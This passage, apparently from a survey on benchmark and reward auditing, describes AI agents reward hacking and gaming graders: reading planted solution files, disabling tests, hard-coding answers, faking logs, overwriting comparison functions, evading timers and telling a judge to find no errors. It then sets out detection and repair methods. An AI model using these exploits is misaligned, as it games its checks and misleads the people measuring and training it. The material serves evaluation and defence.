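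Telling the agent the rules helps, but not reliably. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a general request to avoid unintended solutions cut GPT-5.6-Sol's use of the planted files by more than half, to 15.9% of runs. An instruction not to access solution or test files cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose by 12 percentage points to 59.8% with the general request, and it still used the files in 16.3% of runs when the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it.

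### How well reviewers find cheats in logs

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a large-scale inspection of trajectories in CAISI's own logs. Three language models read each log together with the run's score, the intended solution and a list of known cheats for that benchmark, including examples of what should and shouldn't count. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the detections that averaged at least 5. People then checked every successful cheat that CAISI reported.

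Hamin and Edelman divide the cheats into two categories. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring system. The last column of this table shows the results of applying the sorting test to their findings.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Category | Share of logs (lower bound) | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
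| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% | Actions |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% | Actions |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or added logic for specific tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% | Final output |
| CVE-Bench (internal) | Crashed the server without using the specified vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% | Actions |

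The category of a cheat doesn't determine whether it is visible in the output. In grader gaming, for example, a disabled check is visible in the patch, but a crashed server looks the same however the agent crashed it. Detecting solution contamination usually requires the trajectory, because the correct secret string on Cybench is the same whether the agent solved the challenge or found the string online.

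The shares are lower bounds because people checked the flagged runs, but nobody knows how many cheats the reviewers missed. CAISI found it useful to have the reviewers flag too much at first, such as every internet search, and to remove the false alarms later. Giving the reviewers the intended solution also made them considerably more reliable.

AISI has since reported higher rates, but they aren't comparable with CAISI's. AISI counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes to reach a goal, while CAISI's percentages count only runs that succeeded by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI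 model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases.

### Tests, file checks and judges compared

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting cheating on 154 hard programming-contest problems. They held back 30% of the test cases (up to ten per problem), recorded edits to the test files, and had language models judge the finished programs. The agent worked in a folder with the problem, the remaining test cases and the testing script, and it could edit all of them. People reviewed the runs that any method flagged. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests rejected some correct answers.

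The held-out tests raised many false alarms. Fourteen programs from three coding agents passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning programs that work on many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristics, all by Claude Code, passed every test because the benchmark's test cases didn't cover enough kinds of input.

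Checking for file edits found little on the 145 clear problems. It flagged Gemini's edit and five deletions of the testing script (another part of the paper gives six), and the program was correct in every case. The deletions were probably habitual tidying. This check can't detect hard-coded answers, because an agent can write them into its own program without touching the tests.

The judges did best. They examined 308 programs from two of the agents, including 12 that people had confirmed as cheats. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheats, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. On the ambiguous problems, each raised two false alarms and missed two known cheats. Twelve cheats are too few to rank the judges. People only spot-checked the programs that nothing had flagged, so there may also be cheats that all the judges missed.

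These judges saw only the problem and the finished program, so their success is evidence only about inspecting outputs. They could recognise a table of hard-coded answers, but they could not have told that an agent had copied a correct program. Gabor and colleagues also expect judging to be harder on larger code bases with more complex goals.

### Detecting hacks by contrast

Results on full trajectories are much weaker. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a test set called TRACE, which is unrelated to the method of the same name in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. The test set contains 517 coding conversations, 268 with a reward hack and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them.

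The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it judged one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare conversations in a group. This rate is a macro F1 score, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of hacks detected. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of hacks the model found. The macro version averages the F1 for hacks with the F1 for honest runs. On a set this evenly divided, a coin toss would score about 50%. The models can score below that because they call so many hacks honest. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

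Comparing conversations helped all the models. Most of the improvement in naming the type of hack came from seeing five conversations instead of one, and seeing ten added little more. The models also did better when 90% of the group was honest than when 25% was, presumably because a hack stands out more among normal runs. Reinforcement learning already produces a group of attempts at the same task, so an auditor can make this comparison with little extra work.

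The models were good at naming mechanical hacks, such as changes to tests, and poor at naming those that depend on context, such as leaked information or misuse of a tool. They also often wrongly called a run honest when the user accepted the result or the agent was open about its shortcut. Instructions for a reviewer should therefore tell it to compare the agent's actions with the written intent and ignore whether the user was satisfied.

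The gap between this study's results and those of *EvilGenie* is probably due more to the material than to the reviewers. A contest program is short, and a hard-coded answer in it is easy to spot. The TRACE conversations average 26 turns, and their hacks were meant to be hard to find. Newer models may do better on both kinds of material.

A reviewer with limited time should probably read the beginning of each log first. In 160 runs from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first uses of the planted files came in the first quarter of the run. This pattern may not hold for exploits that an agent tries only after honest attempts have failed.

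### From the evidence to the fix

If the output shows the exploit, the fix can be a new criterion or test. A criterion can require the response to explain how plasma volume and red cell mass change, so a list of terms no longer earns credit. Held-out tests can catch hard-coded answers, though they also raise some false alarms.

Helff and colleagues tried such a fix by training two copies of Olmo-3-7B on the train puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one on the original task and the other on the renamed version. After about 250 steps, the first copy began to score higher on the original task than on the renamed one, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. The second copy's gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that checking the output can remove the incentive for a shortcut that is visible there.

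If only the trajectory reveals the exploit, another criterion for the output won't help. The auditor can instead change the environment, add logging or add a process check:

- Environment: developers can delete later versions of the code from the repository's history, block internet access or isolate the grader from the agent. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. In its cybersecurity evaluations, it allows software installation and a list of approved sites, because agents also use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.
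- Logging: a program can record every access to a protected file, as in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, and a complete list of experiments makes selective reporting easier to find.
- Process check: a person or a judge reads the trajectory and fails any run that broke a written rule. CAISI suggests removing such runs by hand if they are rare and building the check into the score if they are common.

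Changing the environment is usually the best choice where it's possible, because it removes the opportunity to cheat and doesn't rely on a reviewer to notice. But it may not be enough. The AI company Poolside found that its agent could take reference solutions from the repository history on a coding benchmark, so it removed the history. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that this hack was the shallowest of several layers, and that changes to the benchmark alone could not stop the deepest ones. It attributes part of the problem to not telling models clearly enough what counts as cheating.

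Process checks carry a further risk in training, because rewarding clean-looking trajectories can teach a system to look clean.

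## Writing a fix that honest work still passes

Once an auditor knows what evidence reveals an exploit, the next job is to change the rubric, the grader or the task so that the exploit no longer earns credit but honest solutions still do. Honest solutions are easy to neglect because the auditor always has the exploit to test a fix against, but may have only one honest solution or none.

### Choosing the kind of fix

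| Fix | Loopholes it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missing criterion | Requirements that the rubric omits | A rubric for a calculation gains a criterion for the decision that depends on it |
| Tighten the wording | Ambiguous criteria, credit for implied or imprecise matches | "Mentions the risks" becomes "names bleeding as a risk of the drug" |
| Split a compound criterion | Credit for partly met criteria | The greater rise in plasma volume and the thinner blood become two criteria |
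| Penalize a named error | False or harmful additions | A market report loses points if it counts the whole market as the company's revenue |
| Replace a claim with a measurement | Invented evidence, weak string matching, checks that look only for signs of success | The grader watches a process stop instead of reading about it in a log |
| Move the grader out of the agent's reach | Isolation failures, results that the agent could have written | The tests run in a fresh container after the agent has finished |
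| Remove the task | Cheating and honest work that leave the same evidence | Secure deletion of a file, where the grader cannot see the disk |

The table leaves out two common faults. A wrong answer key needs correcting by someone who has checked the facts. If a judge gives higher scores to answers that contain self-praise, the auditor has to change the judge or its instructions, because no criterion causes the problem.

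Penalties suit errors that a model is likely to make. Dai and colleagues give the example of a question about an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. One answer scored well even though it gave the patient one point for age on a stroke-risk scale instead of the correct two. It also recommended a reduced dose of the blood thinner apixaban without the weight or kidney results that could justify it. New criteria covered both errors, and the trained model's reward on the question fell from 0.94 to 0.48. The fall alone doesn't prove the fix was good, since a rubric that rejected sound answers would also have lowered the reward.

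A penalty has to be heavy enough to matter. Suppose the weights in a rubric add up to $W$ and the exploit's lead over the honest solution is $\Delta$. If a new criterion of weight $w$ penalizes only the exploit, the scoring formula from the first section gives a new lead of

$$\Delta'=\frac{W\Delta-w}{W+w}$$

The honest solution therefore moves ahead only if $w$ is greater than $W\Delta$. The market report led the honest answer by 0.36. If the weights in that rubric added up to 20, a penalty of 5 would leave the report ahead by about 0.09, and a penalty of 8 would put it slightly behind. In Dai and colleagues' runs, the exploit's lead averaged 0.40 and each accepted criterion reduced it by 0.23 on average, so one new criterion was often not enough.

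Measurements help when the grader has been relying on something the agent can write itself. In one task that Zeng and colleagues repaired, the agent had to fix a program that shuts down its worker processes. The grader checked a log for shutdown messages, and the attacker got full reward by faking them. The revised grader measured how long the processes ran. For a rubric that requires citing studies, the equivalent fix is to let the judge look them up.

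Some tasks have no good fix. Zhong and colleagues describe one in which the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so checking the end state can't distinguish the two. A log of the agent's commands might distinguish them, but otherwise the designers have to rebuild the environment or drop the task. Repairing or dropping tasks can take a lot of work. For version 2 of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the maintainers repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks, which Rajan reports took 404 hours of engineers' time, or about 50 minutes per task.

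### Moving the grader out of reach

Isolation stops an agent from changing the tests, the programs that run them or the file that holds the score. Zeng and colleagues set it up automatically:

1. They run the reference solution in a throwaway container and record which files it changes.
2. From those files and the paths that the tests mention, they make a list of outputs that the grader needs.
3. After each run, they copy only the listed outputs into a fresh container and run the tests there.
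4. A language model then attempts the task, with the reference solution as a hint, to check that the task is still solvable.

The list of outputs the agent hands in is part of the defence. At first, it usually includes the agent's whole working folder. On one task from the astronomy library Astropy, this let the agent hand in its own tests, which replaced the real ones. The repair limited the list to the source file the agent was supposed to fix and added the grader's own tests.

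On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, isolation alone reduced Claude Opus 5's attack success rate from 69.9% to 30.1% when the model saw only the task. Its honest success rate barely changed, from 93.1% to 94.4%. But isolation doesn't improve a weak check, so it hardly hindered attacks when the attacker could see the grader's code. Better checks can't replace isolation, either. When Zeng and colleagues ran their full repair process without isolation, an attacker with a list of known exploits still succeeded in 82.0% of attempts, compared with 5.2% with isolation.

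A second container is not enough if the grader has to run the submitted program. KernelBench's original timer was a Python function that a submitted program could replace with one that always returned zero. Zeng and colleagues therefore also moved the timing into a separate process.

### Accepting a change to a rubric

Yang and colleagues accept a revised rubric if the exploit, which had full marks, now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The reviewer sees the verdicts under both rubrics and checks that the failed criterion catches the confirmed defect, that the revision keeps the other valid criteria, and that it doesn't penalize any correct answer. For the Paris question, requiring the response to say that Paris is in Europe would catch the exploit, but it would also fail an honest response that only names the capital. The criterion can avoid this by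 requiring only that the response not misstate where Paris is.

The reviewer also checks that each criterion has three properties:

- Atomic: it covers one requirement. A judge who overlooks half of a compound criterion gives full credit for half the work, and an auditor can't repair one half without touching the other.
- Self-contained: it includes the facts needed to apply it. "Scores the patient's stroke risk correctly" depends on the judge's medical knowledge, whereas "gives two points for the patient's age" does not.
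- Non-overlapping: it doesn't reward something that another criterion already rewards. If one criterion gives 5 points for a safety warning and another gives 5 for advice to see a doctor, a single stock sentence can earn 10.

Self-contained criteria probably help weak judges most. Yang and colleagues found that the revised rubrics brought the largest relative gains in accuracy with GPT-4o-mini, their weakest judge, on two of three groups of test sets. The repairs mostly changed existing criteria rather than adding new ones. On one group of test sets, the average rubric grew from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

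The acceptance rule has two gaps. Nobody scores an honest answer under the revised rubric, so the claim that valid answers still pass is only the reviewer's opinion. The exploit also only has to lose some credit. Under a rubric with five equally weighted criteria, an exploit that fails one and passes the rest still scores 0.8, which may be more than the model's honest attempts earn.

Dai and colleagues deal with both problems by comparing the exploit with an honest answer. The judge applies each proposed criterion to both answers. The system keeps a new penalty only if it applies to the exploit and not to the honest answer, and a new reward only if the honest answer earns it and the exploit doesn't. The model then rewrites the task and rubric together, and the system adopts the result only if a fresh attack gets a smaller lead than before.

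Testing a new criterion on only one honest answer can miss a bad criterion, however. Suppose the honest answer about the 82-year-old happens to recommend a walking frame and the exploit does not. A criterion that rewards walking frames would pass the test, although many good answers would not mention one. About four fifths of the criteria that Dai and colleagues accepted were rewards, even though missing penalties were the most common fault they found in their rubrics. Some of those rewards may work like penalties, for instance by requiring the right number of points for age, but others may reward incidental details. An auditor can reduce this risk by trying each new criterion on several honest answers, including a short one.

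### Accepting a change to grading code

Tests often reject correct work even before anyone tries to close a loophole. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified. According to Rajan, at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for such failures.

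In their June study, Zhong and colleagues normally test each fix with a solver, a language model that attempts the task honestly, and undo the fix if the solver fails. On KernelBench, they ran the reference solution instead to save time, and missed a serious fault. One fix disabled a Python module that attackers had used to inspect the running grader. The same module is needed by `load_inline`, a function that the task instructions show models how to use to submit custom GPU code. The reference solution never calls `load_inline`, so it still passed. The pass rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions fell from 98% under the original grader to zero under the final revised one.

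The fixer noticed the problem once, when it tried a `load_inline` solution of its own and saw it fail. It narrowed the defence, which raised the honest pass rate to 94%, but in later rounds it copied the broad version back from a pool of fixes shared between tasks. After the process finished, Zhong and colleagues had the fixer relax this defence and a second one that ran each timing trial in isolation and broke some solutions that called a GPU library directly. The honest pass rate returned to 98% and the attack success rate stayed at 0%, so the stricter defences had blocked honest work without stopping any further attacks in the test. The 0% in the study's main results comes from the relaxed grader.

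A solver doesn't prevent every such loss. On Terminal-Bench, where Zhong and colleagues did use one, the honest success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, where the agent had to debug a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with those of a reference. The test stopped attackers from faking a successful result, but it also rejected honest solutions that legitimately changed the formula.

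In October, Zeng and colleagues added two further tests. A fix now has to pass three gates:

- Patch review: a model compares the old and new graders. It blocks fixes that weaken a check without an adequate replacement, hide the tests or demand more precision than the task does.
- Replay: every saved honest solution has to pass the new grader. The collection starts with the reference solution, where it is usable, and earlier runs by weaker models that a check found legitimate.
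- Fresh solve: a model that sees only the original instructions solves the task again. If its solution passes, it joins the collection for later replays.

If a fix fails, the fixer learns why and can try again. The fixer's instructions recommend testing a program's behavior rather than the look of its source code, so that honest approaches nobody has sampled can still pass.

A task that required a command-line image classifier shows why the fresh solve is useful. An attacker had looked up the answers by file name, so the fixer added checks on the content of the images and shortened the list of files sent to the grader. All 11 saved solutions passed, but the fresh solver's program failed because it depended on `cli_tool.py`, which was no longer on the list. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept the new checks, and everything passed.

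### Repairs that only a model has checked

Rajan measured how often model-written repairs work. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests for 11 flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 8 of which were actually hackable. A language-model judge then decided whether each test blocked its exploit, and Rajan ran the tests to see whether the judge was right.

In one run, a gate first tried every new test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. In a sample that Rajan examined, the faults were basic, such as a wrong import path or a requirement for the opposite of the documented behaviour. A test with a wrong import path fails every submission, including the exploit, so an auditor who ran it only on the exploit would think it worked.

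The gate removes such tests, but not tests that fail to block the exploit. Across three runs with a gate, 42 of the judge's claims that a test blocked an exploit could be checked by execution, and 16 of those were wrong. In all 16 cases, both the exploit and the reference solution passed the new test.

In the run without a gate, the judge marked 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired, and execution confirmed 1. With a gate, it marked 5 and execution confirmed 2. The second result is harder to interpret because, after a file mix-up, most of the new tests targeted different exploits from the confirmed ones. Another script dropped the parts of a patch that didn't fit and ran the tests anyway. Neither mistake produced an error message. A repair script should stop if it can't apply the whole patch.

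Models can still write good repairs if you run them to decide which ones to keep. In later work on the SWE-smith training data, Rajan required each new test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong fix. At least one test met both conditions for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes.

These tests have been checked against only one honest solution, the weakness that the KernelBench case exposed. Rajan also wrote tests for 12 wrong patches on the DeepSWE leaderboard and ran them on 437 patches that had passed the old tests. The new tests rejected 31 patches. Twelve were the known wrong ones, and nobody has reviewed the other 19, which may be further exploits or honest work.

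Some fixes also depend on expert judgment. One scientific grader accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high. Rajan left the grader unrepaired because an expert in the field has to decide how much error an honest method may produce.

### What the gates cost

Gates make a grader easier to attack, because they reject some fixes that would have stopped exploits. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. For single repair, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated task, then had the fixer address them all at once. For repeated repair, they alternated attacks and fixes for up to 15 rounds. Claude Opus 5 then attempted each version, both honestly and as an attacker.

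| Grader | Honest success | Attack success, task only | Attack success, grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, no repair | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Single repair with gates | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Single repair without gates | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated repair with gates | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Repeated repair without gates | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The single repair with gates lowered the success of informed attacks by 12.8 percentage points and honest success by only 0.6. Removing the gates lowered each by another 10.8 points. This would be expected if many of the additional fixes made the tests harder for any submission to pass, though the totals can't prove it. Opus 5 couldn't honestly solve 12 tasks in three attempts without gates, compared with 2 with gates.

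More rounds of repair are a better way to block attacks than removing the gates. Repeated repair with gates had a higher honest success rate and lower attack success rates than a single repair without them. It also cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, compared with $0.24, so part of the advantage may come from the extra computation. Even after repeated repair with gates, a re-attack with the grader's code succeeded more than half the time.

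The three gates overlap. Honest success under repeated repair fell from 91.2% to 87.6% without replay, but it was 91.5% without the fresh solve and 93.5% without patch review. Only removing all three caused the large drop. Replay is therefore probably the best choice for an auditor who can run only one gate, using the most varied honest solutions available. Patch review serves a different purpose. It catches fixes that weaken the tests, which make honest work more likely to pass. Without it, attacks succeeded slightly more often.

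A grader that is too strict can be worse for training than one with a known loophole. If honest work always fails on a task and an exploit still passes, the exploit is the only behaviour that training can reinforce. An auditor who can't find a fix that passes the gates should set the task aside until someone finds one.

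## Whether the revision leaves, promotes or creates exploits

A fix can pass every check and still leave the reward easy to cheat. Replaying the old exploit tests only that exploit, so the auditor runs a fresh search for exploits in the revision. If the search finds a new exploit, the revision may have created it, or it may have worked all along without anyone noticing. If the revision created the exploit, the auditor should change the revision or consider going back to the old version. If the exploit already worked before the revision, going back would not remove it and would restore the old exploit as well.

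### Scoring everything under both versions

The way to find out is to score the same work under the old and new versions:

1. Keep a complete copy of the old version, including the judge model, its instructions and, for agent tasks, the environment.
2. Re-attack the new version and confirm any exploits that the search finds.
3. Score the old exploits, the new exploits and several honest solutions under both versions. A judge's verdicts can vary, so each criterion needs more than one vote. Dai and colleagues take the majority of three.
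4. Compute each exploit's lead under each version, using the same honest solutions both times.

An exploit wins if its lead is zero or more. There are four possible outcomes:

- Closed: the exploit won under the old version and loses under the new one.
- Left open: it wins under both.
- Promoted: it scored well under the old version but trailed a better exploit, and it is now the best remaining route.
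- Created: it lost under the old version and wins under the new one.

Suppose a medical rubric gives credit for mentioning each topic, and a revision requires a definite claim about each topic and adds a criterion for naming studies. Suppose also that an honest answer scores 0.60 under the old rubric and 0.65 under the new one.

| Exploit | Old score | New score | Old lead | New lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
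| A list of key terms | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.35 | Closed |
| A sound answer with a dangerous error added | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Left open |
| Textbook statements that ignore the question | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Promoted |
| Invented studies | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.15 | Created |

Of the three exploits that win under the new rubric, the revision created only the invented studies. An auditor who didn't also score them under the old rubric might blame the revision for all three. The textbook statements have the same lead as before, but it is now the largest, so a model in training is more likely to settle on them. A revision can therefore make an exploit more common without creating it.

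Zeng and colleagues describe what is probably a real example of promotion. In their task about shutting down worker processes, the attacker first faked log messages. Once the grader began measuring how long the processes ran, the attacker's program rewrote a worker it was supposed to stop by force so that the worker would exit by itself. That trick would presumably have passed the old log check too, but faking the messages was easier.

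The honest scores need attention as well, because a lead can shrink when a rubric becomes too easy. Dai and colleagues' system keeps a memo of advice for the model that writes rubrics. If the system judged the memo only by the exploits' average lead, it could favour advice that raised honest scores through lenient rubrics. It therefore scores each version of the memo as

$$g=\bar\Delta+\kappa\,\max\left(0,\;\bar s-\bar s_0-\tau\right)$$

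where lower is better. Here $\bar\Delta$ is the exploits' average lead, $\bar s$ is the average honest score, and $\bar s_0$ is the honest score under the first version measured. The researchers set $\kappa$ to 2 and $\tau$ to 0.02. Suppose the lead falls from 0.40 to 0.30 only because honest scores have risen by 0.10. The penalty is 2 × (0.10 − 0.02), or 0.16, so $g$ rises from 0.40 to 0.46 and the system goes back to the earlier memo.

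Some revisions prevent a clean comparison between the old and new rubrics. Dai and colleagues' system rewrites the question and the rubric together before training starts, so an answer to the new question can't fairly be scored under the old rubric. An auditor who changes the rubric first and the question later can compare the versions at each step. For agent tasks, the auditor may also need to repeat the exploit's actions in the old environment, since the finished files alone may not reproduce the exploit.

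### New exploits of old loopholes

An exploit can also depend on a part of the grader that exists only in the new version. This happened in Zeng and colleagues' Astropy task. After the first repair stopped agents from handing in their own tests, the attacks and repairs continued:

- The attacker replaced a function from the numerical library NumPy, which the tests used to compare results, with one that did nothing.
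- The fixer wrote a separate comparison function for the tests.
- The attacker's code inspected the program that was calling it, found the new function and overwrote that too.
- The fixer moved the comparisons into the body of the tests, so there was no longer a separate function to overwrite.
- Later attacks supplied made-up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. The fixer responded by checking correctness independently and requiring every test to run.

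The repair left a loophole open, because submitted code could still alter the checks while they ran. The attack on NumPy had already relied on this weakness, and the attack on the new comparison function relied on it too. Running the submitted code in a separate process from the checks would probably have stopped both. By its scores alone, the second attack looks like an exploit that the revision created, since it would fail under the previous grader, but it would fail there only because that grader didn't have the comparison function.

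The auditor should therefore score a new exploit under the old version exactly as found and, if it loses, try adapting it. If a small change makes it win, the loophole existed before the revision. Only an exploit that has no working equivalent under the old version is evidence that the revision created a loophole.

### How a fix creates an exploit

Revisions can create exploits in several ways:

- Rewarding a count: a new criterion gives a point for each risk that a response names. A response can now earn points by padding its list with trivial risks.
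- Adding a penalty: the rubric deducts points for a wrong dose. A response can avoid the deduction by giving no dose at all.
- Requiring a log: a research report must now include a record of its experiments. An agent that ran no experiments can write a false one.
- Setting a threshold: a response gets full marks for naming three side effects. It can name the three mildest and stop before the dangerous one.
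- Adding a judge or script: a second judge now checks the response for errors. A response can include instructions that tell this judge to find none.

A response can also avoid a penalty by rewording the error. Dai and colleagues found answers that did this by attributing a recommendation to other clinicians. The reader still received the bad advice, but the answer no longer matched the criterion.

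The same thing can happen with code. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to write a program that discovers devices, but a made-up report was enough to pass. Repairs to tasks like this had the grader run the submitted program or work out the expected answer independently. The attacker then submitted a program that called the grader's own answer function. If the old grader had no such function, the repair created this loophole. The repair may still have been worthwhile, because calling a hidden function is probably a harder exploit to discover than making up a report.

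The GPU task that the system wrongly labelled "robust" may be another case. Claude Opus 5 beat the repaired grader by moving the calculation off the GPU, where the new timer didn't measure it. Zhong and colleagues describe the original KernelBench timer as measuring elapsed time, so the same trick should have looked slow under it. The new timer, which protected the measurement from tampering, therefore probably created the exploit. Zeng and colleagues call it a "residual attack" but don't report its score under the old timer. A single run with that timer would show whether the exploit was left over from the original grader or created by the repair.

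A repair can also go wrong because there was no loophole to fix. Dai and colleagues' introduction uses "incorrect fixes" for the 17% of cases that involved no loophole, not for fixes that opened new ones. In one tax case, the answer labelled honest used a wrong threshold from a web page, while the answer labelled an exploit calculated the figures correctly. A repair designed to rank the first answer higher could reward the wrong threshold. In a legal case, both answers relied on the same invented statute, so a criterion based on the differences between them would miss that error. The paper doesn't report whether the system repaired either rubric.

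This risk can grow with each round of repair. In the finance and law experiments, false alarms rose from 19% of cases in the first half of training to 30% in the second. As genuine loopholes become rarer, a larger share of alarms may be false, so an auditor should confirm exploits as carefully in later rounds as in the first.

This study also has the closest thing to a direct count of created exploits. In 44 of 12,191 cases (0.4%), an answer earned credit from criteria left over from an earlier repair. That percentage isn't the rate at which repairs create exploits, because the total includes every case, whether or not anyone had repaired its rubric, and the count covers only one kind of created exploit.

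### What fresh searches find

Wang and colleagues tested repairs to the benchmarks that their BenchJack system had exploited. A coding agent patched each benchmark, and the researchers reran the original exploit. Its success rate fell to almost zero on nearly every benchmark, so almost every patch would have passed on this test alone. But when BenchJack searched for exploits again, only four patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

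The researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks that had responded best to the first patch. After three rounds, the hackable share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The other benchmarks would probably do worse, since the first patch had helped them less. The same coding agent, Claude Code, did both the attacking and the patching, so it could have missed the same flaws in both roles.

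Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to basic design. If the agent and the grader share an environment, a patch can block one way of interfering with the grader while others remain. This suggests that most of the new exploits were loopholes the patches left open. The shared environment doesn't fully explain the pattern, though, because the researchers also list isolation failure as a major flaw of SWE-bench Pro, which improved. They also don't report how the new exploits scored on the unpatched benchmarks. The overall rates can't show whether the patches created exploits either, because nearly every task on most of the benchmarks was already hackable.

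Similarly, when Dai and colleagues re-attacked rubrics after a first repair during training, they found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). The repairs still helped. Among tasks whose rewritten versions the system adopted before training, the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer was ahead on 33% of these tasks, up from 0.1%, and led by the required margin of 0.20 on 22%.

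The measured lead falls partly because the system adopts only rewrites that reduce it. Each test also compares just one exploit with one honest answer, so some rewrites will pass by chance, because the new exploit was poor or the new honest answer was good. Attacking the adopted versions once more with new answers would give a fairer estimate.

Sometimes a repair doesn't close the exploit that prompted it. One task asked for a teaching summary about injuries to the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. On a 19-point rubric, the exploit scored 1.00 and a better answer scored 0.47. The system added a 6-point criterion, which passed its acceptance test because only the better answer met it. If no other criterion changed, the exploit still scored higher, with 19/25 (0.76) against 15/25 (0.60).

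The re-attack also could not show whether the repaired rubrics rewarded invented facts, because the attacker's instructions forbade inventing any. The researchers set this rule to test whether a rubric could be satisfied without any knowledge. But many repairs demanded specific facts and figures, and an answer can meet some such demands by making them up. The models in training were told not to make fabricated recommendations, but fabricated citations still made up 10% of the exploit cases in the medical experiments. A re-attacker should be free to use any cheat the revision might reward.

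The repairs made during training added criteria and kept the old ones, so the old rubrics would be easy to reconstruct. Scoring the 247 new exploits under both the old and the repaired rubrics would show how many the repairs created, but Dai and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Attack success before and after repeated repair

Zeng and colleagues give the fullest before-and-after figures. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attacked and repaired the Terminal-Bench and SETA tasks for up to 15 rounds, and GPT-5.6-Terra did the same for KernelBench. Stronger models that had not helped with the repairs then attacked the repaired tasks. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

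| Tasks | What the attacker saw | Original grader | Isolated grader | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 from Terminal-Bench | Task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| 102 from Terminal-Bench | Task and grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| 53 from KernelBench | Task only | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| 53 from KernelBench | Task and grader's code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| 155 from SETA | Task only | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
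| 155 from SETA | Task and grader's code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

The repairs were much better at stopping attackers who couldn't see the grader's code. When Opus 5 could see the code, it still succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, 88.7% of the KernelBench tasks and 86.5% of the SETA tasks. For an auditor counting the graders that still have a loophole, the share of tasks is more relevant than the share of attempts, which measures how easy the loopholes are to exploit.

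More rounds kept helping, but by less per round. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate with the code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Without the code, it fell only from 13.1% to 12.1% after the fifth round.

The success rate of informed attacks was about 20 points lower after repeated repair than after a single repair with the same gates. The extra computation may not be the only reason, because attacks on the original grader can't show how an attacker will respond to the fix. In the Astropy task, the single repair added reliable tests, but they depended on NumPy's comparison functions, which submitted code could replace. Opus 5 succeeded in all three informed attempts against that version and in none of three against the version from repeated repair.

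None of these rates distinguishes exploits the revision created from those it left open. GPT-5.6-Sol's informed success on Terminal-Bench rose from 82.4% to 89.9% after isolation, then fell to 49.3% after the repairs. The isolation may have created new routes, or the attackers may have wasted less effort on tricks that no longer worked. Chance may also have contributed. To find out, someone would have to run each version's successful attacks on the other version.

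### Scoring a fixed set of attacks

Zhong and colleagues' earlier study comes closest to the two-version comparison. For one KernelBench task, they scored the same set of programs under every version of the grader. The set included 49 attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints, 133 attacks based on published exploits, and 49 honest attempts. The researchers later relaxed defences that were too strict, and the results below use the relaxed graders.

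| Version of the grader | Attacks without hints that passed | Attacks with hints that passed | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
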